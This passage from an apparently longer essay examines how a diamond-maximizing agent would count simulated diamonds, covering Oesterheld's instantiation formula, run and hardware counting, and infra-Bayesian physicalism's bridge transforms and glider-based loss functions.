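| These four cells exactly as they are | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01000 | 0.09 |

An indifferent chooser picks each structure with probability 1/16, and a chooser who wants diamond picks this one half the time because it is good at making diamond. The third goal explains the structure perfectly, but its prior is tiny because it is so specific. If eight of the 16 structures were equally good at making diamond, the likelihood for the diamond goal could be at most 1/8, and its degree would fall to about 0.15. Under the formula, increasing entropy is likewise poor evidence of a goal to increase it, since most things do so anyway.

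Oesterheld calculates a structure's welfare by multiplying each goal's degree by the utility of the actual history under that goal and adding the results. He then sums over all times and all finite structures. Identical structures in different places each contribute a term, so the formula assumes Duplication and provides no support for it.

He admits that the priors are ultimately subjective. In the example, a different programming language might make the diamond goal one bit longer to describe, which would halve its prior. If the lost probability went to indifference, the degree would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. The likelihood also depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. The scale of each utility function must be chosen too, since u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts double in the sum. The sum may also be infinite or depend on the order of its terms.

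### From minds to diamonds

Simulated water, like Chalmers's crumbs, lacks the constitution of the real thing, but *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) holds that a mind needs only the right organization. The number of times a simulation is run matters only to an agent that gives simulated diamonds positive weight.

Several of the arguments for Duplication are weaker for an agent that values diamonds, because they rely on copies that feel pain, read thermometers or place bets, and diamonds do none of these things. Duplication still holds for physical diamonds, because Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon atoms, and two identical diamonds contain twice as many as one. The agent could extend this to simulations by counting the data structures in running computers. But it could instead value facts about programs, such as the fact that a certain program produces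 a diamond, and a second run adds no such fact. This is why infra-Bayesian physicalism cannot count identical runs.

The argument from an infinite universe carries over, but Duplication only partly answers it. If infinitely many copies of a diamond already exist, adding one leaves the number infinite. Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term and adding up the differences, which would give the extra diamond its value as long as the order of the terms doesn't matter.

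Unification faces another difficulty in the case of one run against two. If identical runs count once but different runs count separately, the agent can make identical runs count separately by putting a different serial number in an empty corner of each simulated world. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million runs. Closing this loophole would require counting nearly identical runs as one, but Schneider and Olum see no non-arbitrary cutoff, since two simulations may differ by a single atom. The agent could ignore the surrounding worlds and count only kinds of diamond, but then 1,000 identical diamonds within one simulation would also count as one. Counting runs separately avoids these problems, which is a fairly strong practical reason to do it.

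Counting implementations separately still requires a rule for when they are separate. If one simulation loops, so that its second cycle repeats the first exactly, Mallah's independence rule gives a single implementation, because nobody can change the second cycle's starting state without changing the first cycle. He is inclined to count two, which would require another rule, but he also finds it plausible that repetition adds nothing. Large clusters of processors raise a similar problem when they interweave the computations behind many chatbot replies. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, finds it coherent to say either that such a cluster could hold many minds or that it could hold at most one.

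Oesterheld's method needs more adapting than Bostrom's, because diamonds have no goals. One could replace each goal with a program and ask how likely someone who wanted to run that program would be to build this system. A computer assembled by lightning would score high, since the builder is only hypothetical. A relabelled rock would score low, because almost any other rock would serve equally well.

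A system that instantiates a computation badly still instantiates it to some degree. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), Tomasik argued that such borderline cases become more relevant to maximizing agents, because an enormous number of them might make up for a very low degree. If each pebble ran a 1,000-diamond simulation to degree 10⁻⁹, a trillion pebbles would be worth 1,000 full runs, and the agent might prefer pebbles to computers. Oesterheld similarly worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total in his own formula.

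### Thin against thick hardware

Suppose a thin computer simulates 1,000 diamonds, and a thick one runs the same program with twice as much copper. Three ways of counting give these totals.

| System | Count each distinct program once | Count independent runs | Count hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thin computer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two thin computers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One thick computer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
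| The thick computer, split by insulation | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Counting independent runs makes a sheet of insulation worth 1,000 diamonds, although the insulation alters no signal in the actual run. Counting hardware avoids this jump. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* mentions a similar reason for giving larger brains more weight, which is that splitting one brain in half could produce two individuals. But a whole brain can also be seen as one agent with one set of preferences, and the essay leaves the question undecided. The single-agent objection concerns minds and has little force for diamonds, so the case for counting hardware is somewhat stronger here. The universal distribution gives another reason to favour thick hardware, since a larger object may be easier to locate.

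Hardware is hard to count. Schneider and Olum point out that some computers perform every operation twice for reliability, and that every signal in an ordinary computer consists of many electrons. The amount of diamond would then depend on how engineers built the machine. Oesterheld's sum over structures might exaggerate the effect, because it includes every finite set of cells. Ten cells form 1,023 non-empty sets, and 20 cells form more than a million. He relies on the assumption that irrelevant sets get high degrees only for indifference, but he has not shown this.

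An agent that counts independent runs would want its wires as thin as possible, but very thin wires cause errors. Suppose it can replace one perfectly reliable computer, worth 1,000 diamonds, with four thin ones. Each thin computer performs a million operations with a one-in-a-million chance of error in each, and any error ruins the simulation, so each has a 37% chance of finishing correctly. If the fraction by which a run counts comes from the reliability of single gates, a successful run counts almost fully. The four computers are then worth about 1,470 diamonds on average, and the agent should split its hardware. If the fraction is the probability that the whole run goes right, a successful run counts only 0.37, the four are worth about 540 on average, and the agent should keep the reliable computer.

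## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: which facts about programs the world fixes

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a program is running if the state of the world fixes its output. For example, a calculator that shows 63 after someone enters 7 × 9 fixes the answer, because the display would be different if the answer were different. This criterion for instantiation does not involve matching a program's states to a system's states.

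Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021, and Kosoy explained its motivation to Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Agents such as AIXI predict their own inputs, so their hypotheses need both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into the values of a camera's pixels. These rules are far more complicated than the laws. Such agents also take some absurd hypotheses seriously. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, one such hypothesis is that physics changes when every pixel goes black. This is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, although it would be a very contrived addition to a theory of physics.

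Kosoy's remedy is to describe the world from outside. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in the described world where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. This search requires a general criterion for when a world runs a program.

### Assignments, physical states and manifest facts

The theory starts with a finite list R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. An assignment gives every program on the list an output, and Γ is the set of all assignments:

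Γ = Σ^R.

Suppose the list contains only two programs, P and Q, and each prints 0 or 1. Then Γ has four elements, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Every assignment also includes an output for programs that never halt, which causes no problem because nothing in the physical world could contradict it.

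A second set, Φ, contains the possible physical states. Each element describes everything that happens in the world over all of time. Each hypothesis can use a different Φ, so one may be about quantum fields and another about tables and chairs.

A fact about programs is the subset of Γ containing the assignments in which the fact is true. For example, "P prints 1" is the subset {10, 11}. In IBP, α is the set of assignments that the physical state leaves open. It combines all the manifest facts into one, and the world fixes more when α is smaller.

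| α | What the world fixes |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |
| {10, 11} | P prints 1; Q's output is open |
| {10} | P prints 1 and Q prints 0 |
| {00, 11} | P and Q print the same thing; neither output is fixed alone |

P is running if all the assignments in α agree about its output. The last row shows that running and not running are not the only possibilities. A world can also fix only part of an output. For example, it can fix that the answer to a long multiplication is odd without fixing the answer.

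This is a broad notion of running. If α contains assignments that disagree about 7 × 9, then nothing in the world's history depends on the answer, so no calculator or person has ever worked it out, and nobody has ever laid 63 tiles in seven rows of nine.

### Uncertainty without odds

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian agent has only one. It does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set, and economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

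Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has some good hypotheses about the even days but no idea about the odd ones. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd days as fair coin tosses. If a third of those bits are ones, this agent can fail to learn even the regular pattern on the even days, because none of its hypotheses fits the whole sequence. An infra-Bayesian agent can allow every distribution for the odd days. As long as the true distribution is in its set, it does at least as well on average as in its worst case. It would lose this guarantee if it replaced the set with the average of the distributions in it.

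Kosoy and Appel generalize probability distributions slightly. A contribution θ on a finite set X gives each element a non-negative number, and these numbers may add up to less than 1:

θ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and Σ θ(x) ≤ 1.

An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that contains every mixture of its members and the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If it contains a contribution θ, it also contains every contribution obtained by lowering some of θ's numbers. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any member gives it.

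A hypothesis in IBP is an ultracontribution Θ on Γ × Φ, the set of pairs (y, x) of an assignment and a physical state. Θ must contain at least one contribution whose values sum to exactly 1. It represents joint beliefs about programs and physics, including how they are connected.

For example, a lamp could be wired to a computer running P so that the lamp is off if P prints 0 and on if P prints 1. The agent does not know what P prints. Its hypothesis allows any probability distribution over the pairs (0, off) and (1, on), and excludes (0, on) and (1, off). If the lamp were not connected to any computer, the hypothesis would allow all four pairs.

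### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis Θ about assignments and physical states into beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of assignments that x leaves open. The result, Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution. A contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if θ meets two conditions.

- Consistency: supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, where elΓ = {(y, α) : y ∈ α}.
- Rewriting: for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)₊ θ ∈ Θ.

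In the consistency condition, supp θ is the set of triples to which θ assigns a positive value. The condition means that the true outputs never contradict the manifest facts, so if the world fixes that P prints 1, then P prints 1.

The formula in the rewriting condition describes a procedure, which runs from right to left.

1. Choose any function s that turns assignments into assignments, for example one that changes P's output to 1.
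2. In every triple, replace y by s(y), and leave α and x alone. This is the step (s × id)₊.
3. Discard the probability of every triple in which the new assignment is not in α. This is χ.
4. Ignore α, and add up the remaining probabilities for each pair of an assignment and a physical state. This is pr.
5. Check that the result is a member of Θ.

If the world does not fix an output, it should be possible to change the output, keep the physical state the same, and arrive at something the agent already considered possible. Step 3 exempts changes that contradict a manifest fact. This step often removes some probability, so the theory needs contributions that add up to less than 1.

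When θ gives all its probability to one triple (y, α, x), the triple passes the rewriting condition if the hypothesis allows every assignment in α to occur, with certainty, alongside x. If the wired lamp is off, α can't be {0, 1}, because the hypothesis doesn't allow (1, off). So α must be {0}, and P is running. For the disconnected lamp, {0, 1} passes, so P might not be running.

Chalmers's test for implementation is to change part of a physical system and see how the rest responds, whereas the test in IBP is to change the output of a program, which may mean supposing that 7 × 9 is 64. Physics alone does not determine what the world would then be like, so the hypothesis has to specify how the world depends on the program's output. The result therefore depends heavily on the agent's beliefs, which is one reason to doubt whether manifest facts are objective.

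The two tests also classify some systems differently. Chalmers's definition excludes a saved recording of a diamond simulation, but the recording would have been different if the program's outputs had been different, so under IBP it fixes those outputs. Both tests exclude a rock in the sun. The rock would warm up in the same way whatever the simulation printed, so its temperatures don't fix the simulation's output, however anyone labels them.

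An agent can use the transform to find itself, but the list R must include the agent's source code applied to each history of actions and observations it might have. Some copy of the agent counts as having lived through a history if α fixes what the code does at every point before the history ends, and the history's actions match α.

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, such as the fact that ignoring α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions whether the rewriting condition should allow functions that scramble whole assignments arbitrarily, which seems unnatural because an assignment consists of separate outputs for separate programs. The paper's results might still hold under a definition that used fewer functions.

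### Why ordinary probabilities fail

With ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the bridge transform makes nearly every program count as running. Suppose the lamp is disconnected and always off, and the agent gives each of P's two outputs a probability of 50%. The transform should allow that P isn't running in this world. But if α is {0, 1} throughout, a function that changes every output to 0 gives (0, off) a probability of 100%. The agent assigns that pair only 50%, so the rewriting condition fails.

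The same argument works for any program and any single distribution. If a contribution in the transform adds up to 1, α contains only the true assignment, and the world fixes the output of every program on the list. A contribution that adds up to less than 1 can still leave P open, but in this example only with a probability of at most 0.5. If the agent were 99% sure of the output, the limit would be 0.01.

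Knightian uncertainty removes the problem because the agent assigns no probabilities to P's possible outputs. Its set of distributions includes one under which P certainly prints 0 and one under which P certainly prints 1, so the agent considers the result of either rewriting possible.

An agent that is certain of a program's output has the same difficulty as the Bayesian. It considers no other output possible, so α can never contain an alternative. If the agent knows that 2 + 2 = 4, every hypothesis it holds therefore implies that the world is running 2 + 2. This is harmless for such a small sum, but it means the theory can give an informative answer only about programs whose outputs the agent does not already know.

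### A lamp with an unreliable connection

Connections between programs and physical states are often only statistical. The agent might have complete Knightian uncertainty about P's output but know how the output affects the lamp.

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| If P prints 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If P prints 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Here it is

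d = ½ (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel prove that, in cases like this one, the upper probability that the program is not running is 1 − d, or 0.4 here.

The number follows from the rewriting condition. Suppose P prints 0, and some of the probability belongs to triples in which α is {0, 1}. Changing the output to 1 keeps only this part. It must fit within the probabilities for an output of 1, so the lamp can be off in at most 0.3. The lamp can be on in at most 0.1, because that is the highest probability of the lamp being on when P prints 0. These limits add up to 0.4, and in the other 0.6 the world fixes P's output.

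A switch could produce these numbers if it connects the lamp to the computer with probability 0.6, and otherwise to a random device that turns the lamp off three times out of four. The lamp is then off with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 when P prints 0, and with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 when P prints 1.

The same numbers could come from a computer that always runs P and a lamp that sometimes malfunctions. The transform gives 0.4 in both cases because Φ contains only the states of the lamp. If Φ also included the computer's memory, the upper probability that P is not running would fall to 0 for the computer that always runs P. So 0.4 is an upper bound on the probability that P leaves no trace in the states in Φ, not a degree of instantiation like Bostrom's 0.85 of a stream of experience.

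The strength of the trace doesn't matter either. Suppose the lamp's brightness can take any value on a continuous scale, and an output of 1 makes it slightly brighter than an output of 0. P is certainly running if the two brightnesses differ at all, but may not be running if they are identical. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform changes continuously with the hypothesis when Γ and Φ are finite, but it can jump like this when they are infinite. A program's output can therefore stop being a manifest fact at an exact point, which is the kind of sudden cutoff that Bostrom rejected for experience.

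Information about a program can also disappear when the agent combines hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis says that the lamp is on when P prints 1, and another says that the wires are crossed, so the lamp is on when P prints 0. Under either hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output, and P is running. Now suppose a fair coin decided the wiring and Φ includes only the lamp. The lamp is then on with probability 1/2 whatever P prints, and the upper probability that P is not running rises to 1. If Φ also includes the wiring, the physical state reveals the output again, and P is running. An agent with several hypotheses therefore applies the bridge transform to each one separately before combining the results.

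### More computation is never worse

The 2021 transform can show that a program is running, but never that one is not running. If a triple passes and α is shrunk while keeping the true assignment in it, more rewritings contradict α, so step 3 discards more probability and the condition becomes easier to meet. In the extreme case, α contains only the true assignment and every program is running. The transform always includes this possibility, even for the disconnected lamp.

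The upper probability that P is running is therefore always 1. For the unreliable lamp, the upper probabilities of running and not running are 1 and 0.4. Only the 0.4 is informative, because it implies that the probability that P is running is at least 0.6. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states its results in terms of programs not running for the same reason.

Kosoy and Appel argue for this asymmetry because they want a more detailed description of the world to narrow down the possibilities and never add new ones. Someone who looked more closely at a room containing a disconnected lamp might find a tiny computer in the wall that is running P. If the first description of the room had ruled out that P was running, the more detailed one would have had to add that possibility back.

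The asymmetry restricts what an agent can want. In IBP, an agent has a loss function L(y, α), which depends on the outputs of programs and on which of them the world fixes, and it tries to keep the worst expected loss low. Since every smaller α remains possible, the agent acts as if its loss function were

L′(y, α) = max { L(y, β) : β ⊆ α and y ∈ β }.

L′ cannot rise when the world fixes more facts. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

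A monotonic agent can have a reason to run a program, but never a reason to prevent one from running. Suppose a program simulates someone in agony, and an agent has a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it does not. The agent can never exclude the possibility that the program is running somewhere, so L′ is 10 whatever the agent does, and it has no reason to switch off a computer that is running the program. If the losses are reversed, L′ is 10 when the world leaves the program's output open and 0 when the world fixes it, so the agent has a reason to run the program.

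For such an agent, the destruction of everything it cares about is the worst outcome, and adding another world that has no contact with this one can never make things worse. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must therefore regard death as the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself as harmless or better. An agent that only wants more simulated diamonds can follow this principle without difficulty. But most people can imagine a world so miserable that it would be better if it did not exist, and the 2021 theory cannot represent that preference.

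Kosoy and Appel found this odd and suggested several explanations. They thought it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, since people took centuries to stop thinking of their own minds as special. They also suggested that the formalism might be wrong, or that a person who seems to prefer death to some kinds of life may be giving some probability to an afterlife, since an agent can never be sure death is the end. Finally, they considered accepting the principle despite its consequences.

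None of these explanations is very convincing in the case of simulated agony. A person can object to that program without having any view about their own death, and wanting the computer switched off doesn't seem to be a confusion about physics. The suggestion that the formalism was at fault led to the most progress.

### The conservative transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) replaces the 2021 bridge transform with a "conservative" one that can show that a program is not running. The new construction starts from the results of the original transform.

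1. Keep only the maximal elements of Br(Θ). These are the contributions to which nobody can add probability, and in which nobody can move probability to a larger α, without leaving Br(Θ).
2. Apply every rewriting function s to them, and discard contradictions as before.
3. Add whatever mixtures, limits and smaller contributions are needed to make the result an ultracontribution.

In symbols, if Ω is the set of contributions after step 2, then

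CBr(Θ) = the downward closure of the closed convex hull of Ω.

A program therefore runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the disconnected lamp, the largest possible α is {0, 1}, and the transform drops all the smaller sets, so the agent concludes that P is not running. The agent can now prefer a world without the simulated agony to one with it, so the monotonicity principle no longer holds.

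Step 2 is needed to keep an agent's beliefs about running programs coherent. If the agent thinks the world might leave several assignments open, it must allow each of them to be the true one. Otherwise it would know a program's output even though nothing in the world fixes that output. The 2025 post proves that every set of beliefs meeting this requirement comes from the conservative transform of some hypothesis.

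Suppose a computer runs Q if P prints 0 and does nothing if P prints 1. Whether Q is running then reveals P's output, so in a coherent set of beliefs P must be running. If P had more than two possible outputs, the world would only have to fix whether the output was 0.

A drawback of the new transform is that it no longer respects refinement. Removing possibilities from a hypothesis should never add a possibility to the result, but the conservative transform can violate this rule. A small counterexample has one physical state and one program, whose output is 1 or 2. The agent at first knows nothing about the output, then learns that it is 1. The table lists the possible pairs of a true output and a set α.

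| Belief | 2021 transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The output could be 1 or 2 | (1, {1}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| The output is 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

With the 2021 transform, learning the output removes three of the four pairs. With the conservative transform, the agent is at first certain that the program is not running, but after learning the output it is certain that the program is running, even though the pair (1, {1}) was not among the earlier possibilities.

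The top row is perhaps more worrying. The agent's initial belief allows every combination of outputs and physical states, so it represents complete ignorance of how they are connected. The conservative transform turns this ignorance into confidence that they are not connected. People often reason in the same way, for example when they assume that a disconnected lamp doesn't contain a tiny computer, but they don't usually regard the conclusion as certain.

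In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the maximal elements. They rejected this as an easy way out because it would break refinement, which they expected to damage an agent's ability to learn. The new transform still has part of this problem. An agent can learn from experience that a program is running, for example by finding the computer, but it cannot learn with confidence that a program is running nowhere, because a closer look might always reveal a computer it had missed.

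Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the agent's preferences. An agent that needs to prevent some computations has to use the conservative transform, because the 2021 transform makes that preference useless. An agent that only wants certain computations to run could use either, and the 2021 transform has better-behaved mathematics.

### Quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probabilities of the results of any single measurement, but no general rule gives joint probabilities for quantities that can't be measured together. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* represents this gap as Knightian uncertainty. Its hypotheses use the Born rule for each measurement and allow any correlations between measurements, and the agent is completely uncertain about its own policy. The 2021 bridge transform then gives the upper probability that no copy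 of the agent lives through a particular history. On the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement has only one result, so there is only ever one copy of the agent. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs in some branch. IBP falls between the two, because several copies with different histories can exist at once, but not every branch has to contain a copy. A counterexample shows that the upper probabilities don't match the Copenhagen ones exactly. However, a theorem shows that the upper probability that no copy of the agent experiences an event is close to 1 if the Born rule makes the event very unlikely, and close to 0 if it makes the event very likely. Several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check whether the results also hold for the conservative transform.

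### What remains unproved

The largest gap in IBP is that it has no theory of learning. An agent's regret is the extra loss it suffers because it did not know the truth from the start, and a regret bound is a proven limit on this loss. Nobody has proved regret bounds for agents that use IBP, so there is no guarantee that such an agent would learn which programs its world is running, even if one of its hypotheses were correct.

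Kosoy, who has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, has proposed a definition of learning for it. She argues that an agent cannot in general learn about the physical world safely, because some experiments lead to mistakes it can't undo. But it can learn facts about programs by running them, as long as it has plenty of computing power and the side effects of running them don't matter. Her proposed agent therefore only performs computations during training, and afterwards writes a program that acts in the world. The definition requires regret to approach zero as the available computing power grows, but no one has yet shown that a particular agent meets this requirement.

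The published definitions also still assume, for simplicity, that Γ and Φ are finite. Kosoy has found that the transform for an infinite list of programs needs more structure than a notion of which assignments are close to each other, and has described a structure that seems suitable. There is still no agreed rule for how probable each hypothesis should be before the agent has any evidence. Kosoy and Appel favour simple hypotheses, but they left the exact form of this preference open.

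There is also no axiomatic characterization of the bridge transform, meaning a list of properties that any reasonable transform should have, with a proof that only one transform has them all. The 2021 and conservative transforms give different results even for a simple case like a disconnected lamp, and each has an attractive property that the other lacks. Until someone finds a convincing list, the choice between them depends on whether it seems worse for an agent to be unable to object to a computation or to become certain too easily that the computation is not happening.

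## How infra-Bayesian physicalism values diamonds

Whichever bridge transform it uses, an agent based on infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) needs a loss function, and a diamond maximizer's must mention diamonds. Kosoy and Appel rejected counting the diamonds in the physical states, Φ, because each hypothesis has its own Φ and would need an extra rule for finding diamonds in it. That would be another bridge rule, with the same problem as in the example of the towel over the camera. Once a hypothesis contains a rule for recognizing paperclips, for example, it takes very little more to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

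Kosoy and Appel instead assign value to the computations that physical processes carry out. Kosoy told Filan that the designer of an agent that wants paperclips chooses a model of physics in which "paperclip" can be defined, and the agent then wants the world to run simulations of universes that contain many paperclips. For a diamond maximizer, "diamond" means a pattern in a chosen theory of physics, and a history containing diamonds is real if the world instantiates the computation of that history. A carbon diamond at the base level counts because its matter carries out this computation just by obeying the laws of physics.

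### Gliders in the Game of Life

Kosoy and Appel worked out the details for cellular automata, using an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

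The construction starts with an ordinary loss function L(g), where g is a complete history that gives the state of every cell at every time. For example, L(g) could be minus the number of gliders in g. No finite computer can work out an infinite history, so the definition uses finite pieces. A piece (C, h) consists of a finite set C of cells at particular times and a function h that gives their states. Given α, the set of assignments that the physical world leaves open, a piece is real if it meets two conditions.

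1. The piece contains its own past. If C includes a cell at some time, it also includes every earlier cell that could have affected it.
2. The world fixes the computation of the piece. Take any cell in C and the earlier states in h that determine it. Every assignment in α must agree that the program for the automaton's evolution, when given those earlier states, prints the state that h gives the cell.

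In the Game of Life, an influence travels at most one cell per step. The state of a cell at step 3 depends on 9 cells at step 2, 25 at step 1 and 49 at step 0, so the smallest piece that includes that state has 84 entries.

The second condition also applies to programs that jump several steps at once. A computer that works through the steps one by one never runs those programs separately. But an agent that knows how the programs are related can infer their outputs from the single steps, so the world fixes those outputs too.

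The agent's loss is then

L_phys(y, α) = min over real pieces (C, h) of [ max of L(g) over all histories g that agree with h on C ].

The maximum fills in everything outside the piece in the worst possible way. If a computer simulates 100 steps and stops, the agent assumes there are no gliders after step 100 or outside the simulated region. The histories g don't have to obey the rules of the game, so the gliders may vanish. The minimum then selects the best real piece, and the agent ignores the others.

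When the world fixes more facts, more pieces become real and the loss cannot rise, as the monotonicity principle requires. Other loss functions would satisfy the principle too. Kosoy has said that one could sum over programs instead, and that she and Appel used the minimum because it seemed less extreme.

### A million diamonds against ten million

Kosoy and Appel only sketch the step from gliders to diamonds. Like an automaton, a theory of physics turns earlier states into later ones by a fixed rule, so the same construction should work for it. The designer could start from macroscopic physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or from quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel think these definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and that neither is uniquely right. In their summary, the agent checks which diamond-containing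 histories the world instantiates and takes the best one.

Suppose the history of the base level contains a million diamonds, and the agent can add simulations of other worlds.

| Histories that are real | Diamonds that count |
|---|---|
| Base level, with 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, and a simulation with 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, and a simulation with 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Base level after the loss of all its diamonds, and the simulation with 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

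The small simulation adds nothing, and the large one alone determines the loss. A simulated diamond therefore has no fixed weight w. An agent that can either make one carbon diamond or simulate 1,000 should make the carbon one, because this raises the best total to 1,000,001. If it could instead simulate ten million, it should do that, and it could burn every carbon diamond to power the computer.

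This is a strange way to value diamonds, and it would be stranger for most human goals. Kosoy and Appel argued that if an AI applied the rule to one person's preferences, the outcome would probably be close to the best one for that person. They noted an exception for an AI with several users, which might create a separate world for each user and overlook that one user's world contains things another considers atrocities.

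The choice of theory also affects whether carbon diamonds count. A piece is real only if the program prints exactly the right states. If the designer chose classical physics and the world is quantum, a carbon crystal follows the program only approximately and may not determine the exact positions the program prints. A computer running the classical program would determine them, so the agent might prefer the simulation to the carbon, much as AIXI-atomic did when it ignored everything made of quarks.

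Kosoy and Appel expected that Knightian uncertainty could handle gaps in the chosen theory, but they did not know what to do if the theory was stochastic, meaning that it gives only probabilities for the next state. The program could take the results of chance events as extra inputs. But the world can run a program on any inputs, and the agent counts only the best history, so a simulation whose results were chosen to make every loose carbon atom join a crystal would count as much as one whose results followed the theory's probabilities. Alternatively, the program could output the probabilities, but the world might then determine the probability of a diamond without determining whether there is one.

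This is a serious gap, because quantum mechanics is the best available physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses quantum mechanics as a hypothesis about the world, but a diamond maximizer would also need to use it to define its values.

### Diamonds for free

The formula for automata, taken literally, is much more permissive than the summary about the best history suggests. The problems below are inferences from the definition, not claims by Kosoy and Appel.

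Cells at step 0 have no past, so a piece that contains only such cells meets both conditions automatically. Every possible starting arrangement is therefore real in every world, including a world without computers. If the loss function counts diamonds at step 0, the agent already has the maximum number.

A designer could tell the agent to ignore step 0. A simulation would then have to run for at least one further step, but it could still start from a state full of diamonds. An agent that wants to maximize the peak number of diamonds would value a simulation that starts with ten million diamonds and runs for a moment as much as one that starts with hot gas and runs for billions of years until ten million have formed. If the agent wants diamonds to last, as in Yudkowsky's version of the goal, the simulation has to keep running, but it can still skip the formation of the diamonds.

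The program that computes a cell's next state receives the states of the surrounding cells but not their position on the grid, so a real piece is also real anywhere else on the grid. Two real pieces that don't overlap form a larger real piece. Joining the base history to the small simulation gives 1,001,000 diamonds, and joining it to a copy of itself gives two million. Pieces can be joined without limit, so a loss that counts diamonds has no minimum once a single diamond is real. If the loss function has a cap, the agent reaches the cap immediately and has no reason to do anything else.

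Finally, knowing about a diamond can be enough to make an agent regard it as real. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes. An agent that knows this has to regard the block's history as real, for the same reason it has to regard 2 + 2 as running. This is harmless for a sum, but an agent that wants blocks could satisfy itself by thinking about them. The future of a perfect diamond crystal at rest may be almost as easy to predict as the block's.

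Kosoy and Appel partly defend the idea that known facts are manifest. The agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a fact, the state of the world contains that fact. Another agent that knows this should agree that the fact is manifest. On this view, the diamond's history is running in the agent's memory, which is consistent but probably not what the designer wanted.

One repair is to make the starting state part of the goal, so that the agent counts only histories that begin the way its own universe began. Diamonds can then no longer simply be added to the starting state, and each piece has a definite location. But the designer has then stipulated that diamonds in a simulation with any other starting state have no value, and this covers most simulated diamonds.

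### Copies, hardware and levels

Every loss function in IBP, with or without the optional best-history rule, depends only on the programs' outputs, y, and the manifest facts, α. Neither includes where a program runs or how many times. If one computer has already fixed the output of a diamond simulation, adding an identical second computer does not change α, so the loss stays the same.

Kosoy told Filan that it is not well defined whether the universe is running one copy of a program or 80, because it is unclear where two copies become one. Bostrom dealt with a similar difficulty by allowing fractions of a copy, whereas Kosoy does not count copies.

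Identical diamonds can still count separately, because L(g) counts the diamonds within a history. A simulated vault with three identical diamonds counts as three, while a simulation with one diamond counts as one even if it is run three times. Likewise, two copies of a program can matter if both are parts of a larger computation that the agent values.

Kosoy said that an IBP agent has to accept that a thing and a simulation of it are the same. Filan asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of classical physics and a classical world that contains a simulation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them. An agent also can't want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum.

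The agent can avoid this problem if it values a program that includes the host world. The quantum history in the first of Filan's worlds contains a computer that simulates classical physics, while the history in the second need not. The two worlds therefore run different programs, and a loss function about the whole quantum world, including the computer, could treat them differently.

For an agent that values only the diamond's own history, the five cases come out as follows.

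| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Base against simulated diamond | Equal, if both follow the chosen theory exactly; under the best-history rule, only the better history counts |
| One run against two | Equal |
| Thin against thick hardware | Equal, apart from reliability |
| A simulation inside a simulation | The same as at the base level |
| A rock relabelled as a computer | The rock contains no simulated diamonds |

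Reliability matters because it affects the probability that the world determines the program's output. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between one reliable computer, worth 1,000 diamonds, and four thin ones that each have a 37% chance of finishing correctly. If the errors are independent, at least one of the four finishes correctly about 84% of the time. Since extra successes add no value, the four thin computers are together worth about 840 diamonds on average, and the agent should keep the reliable one.

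When one simulation runs inside another, the outer program's output depends on the inner program's output, so a world that determines the outer output can also determine the inner one. The agent's hypothesis has to include this dependence. If the agent doesn't know that the outer world contains a computer, it may not conclude that the inner program is running.

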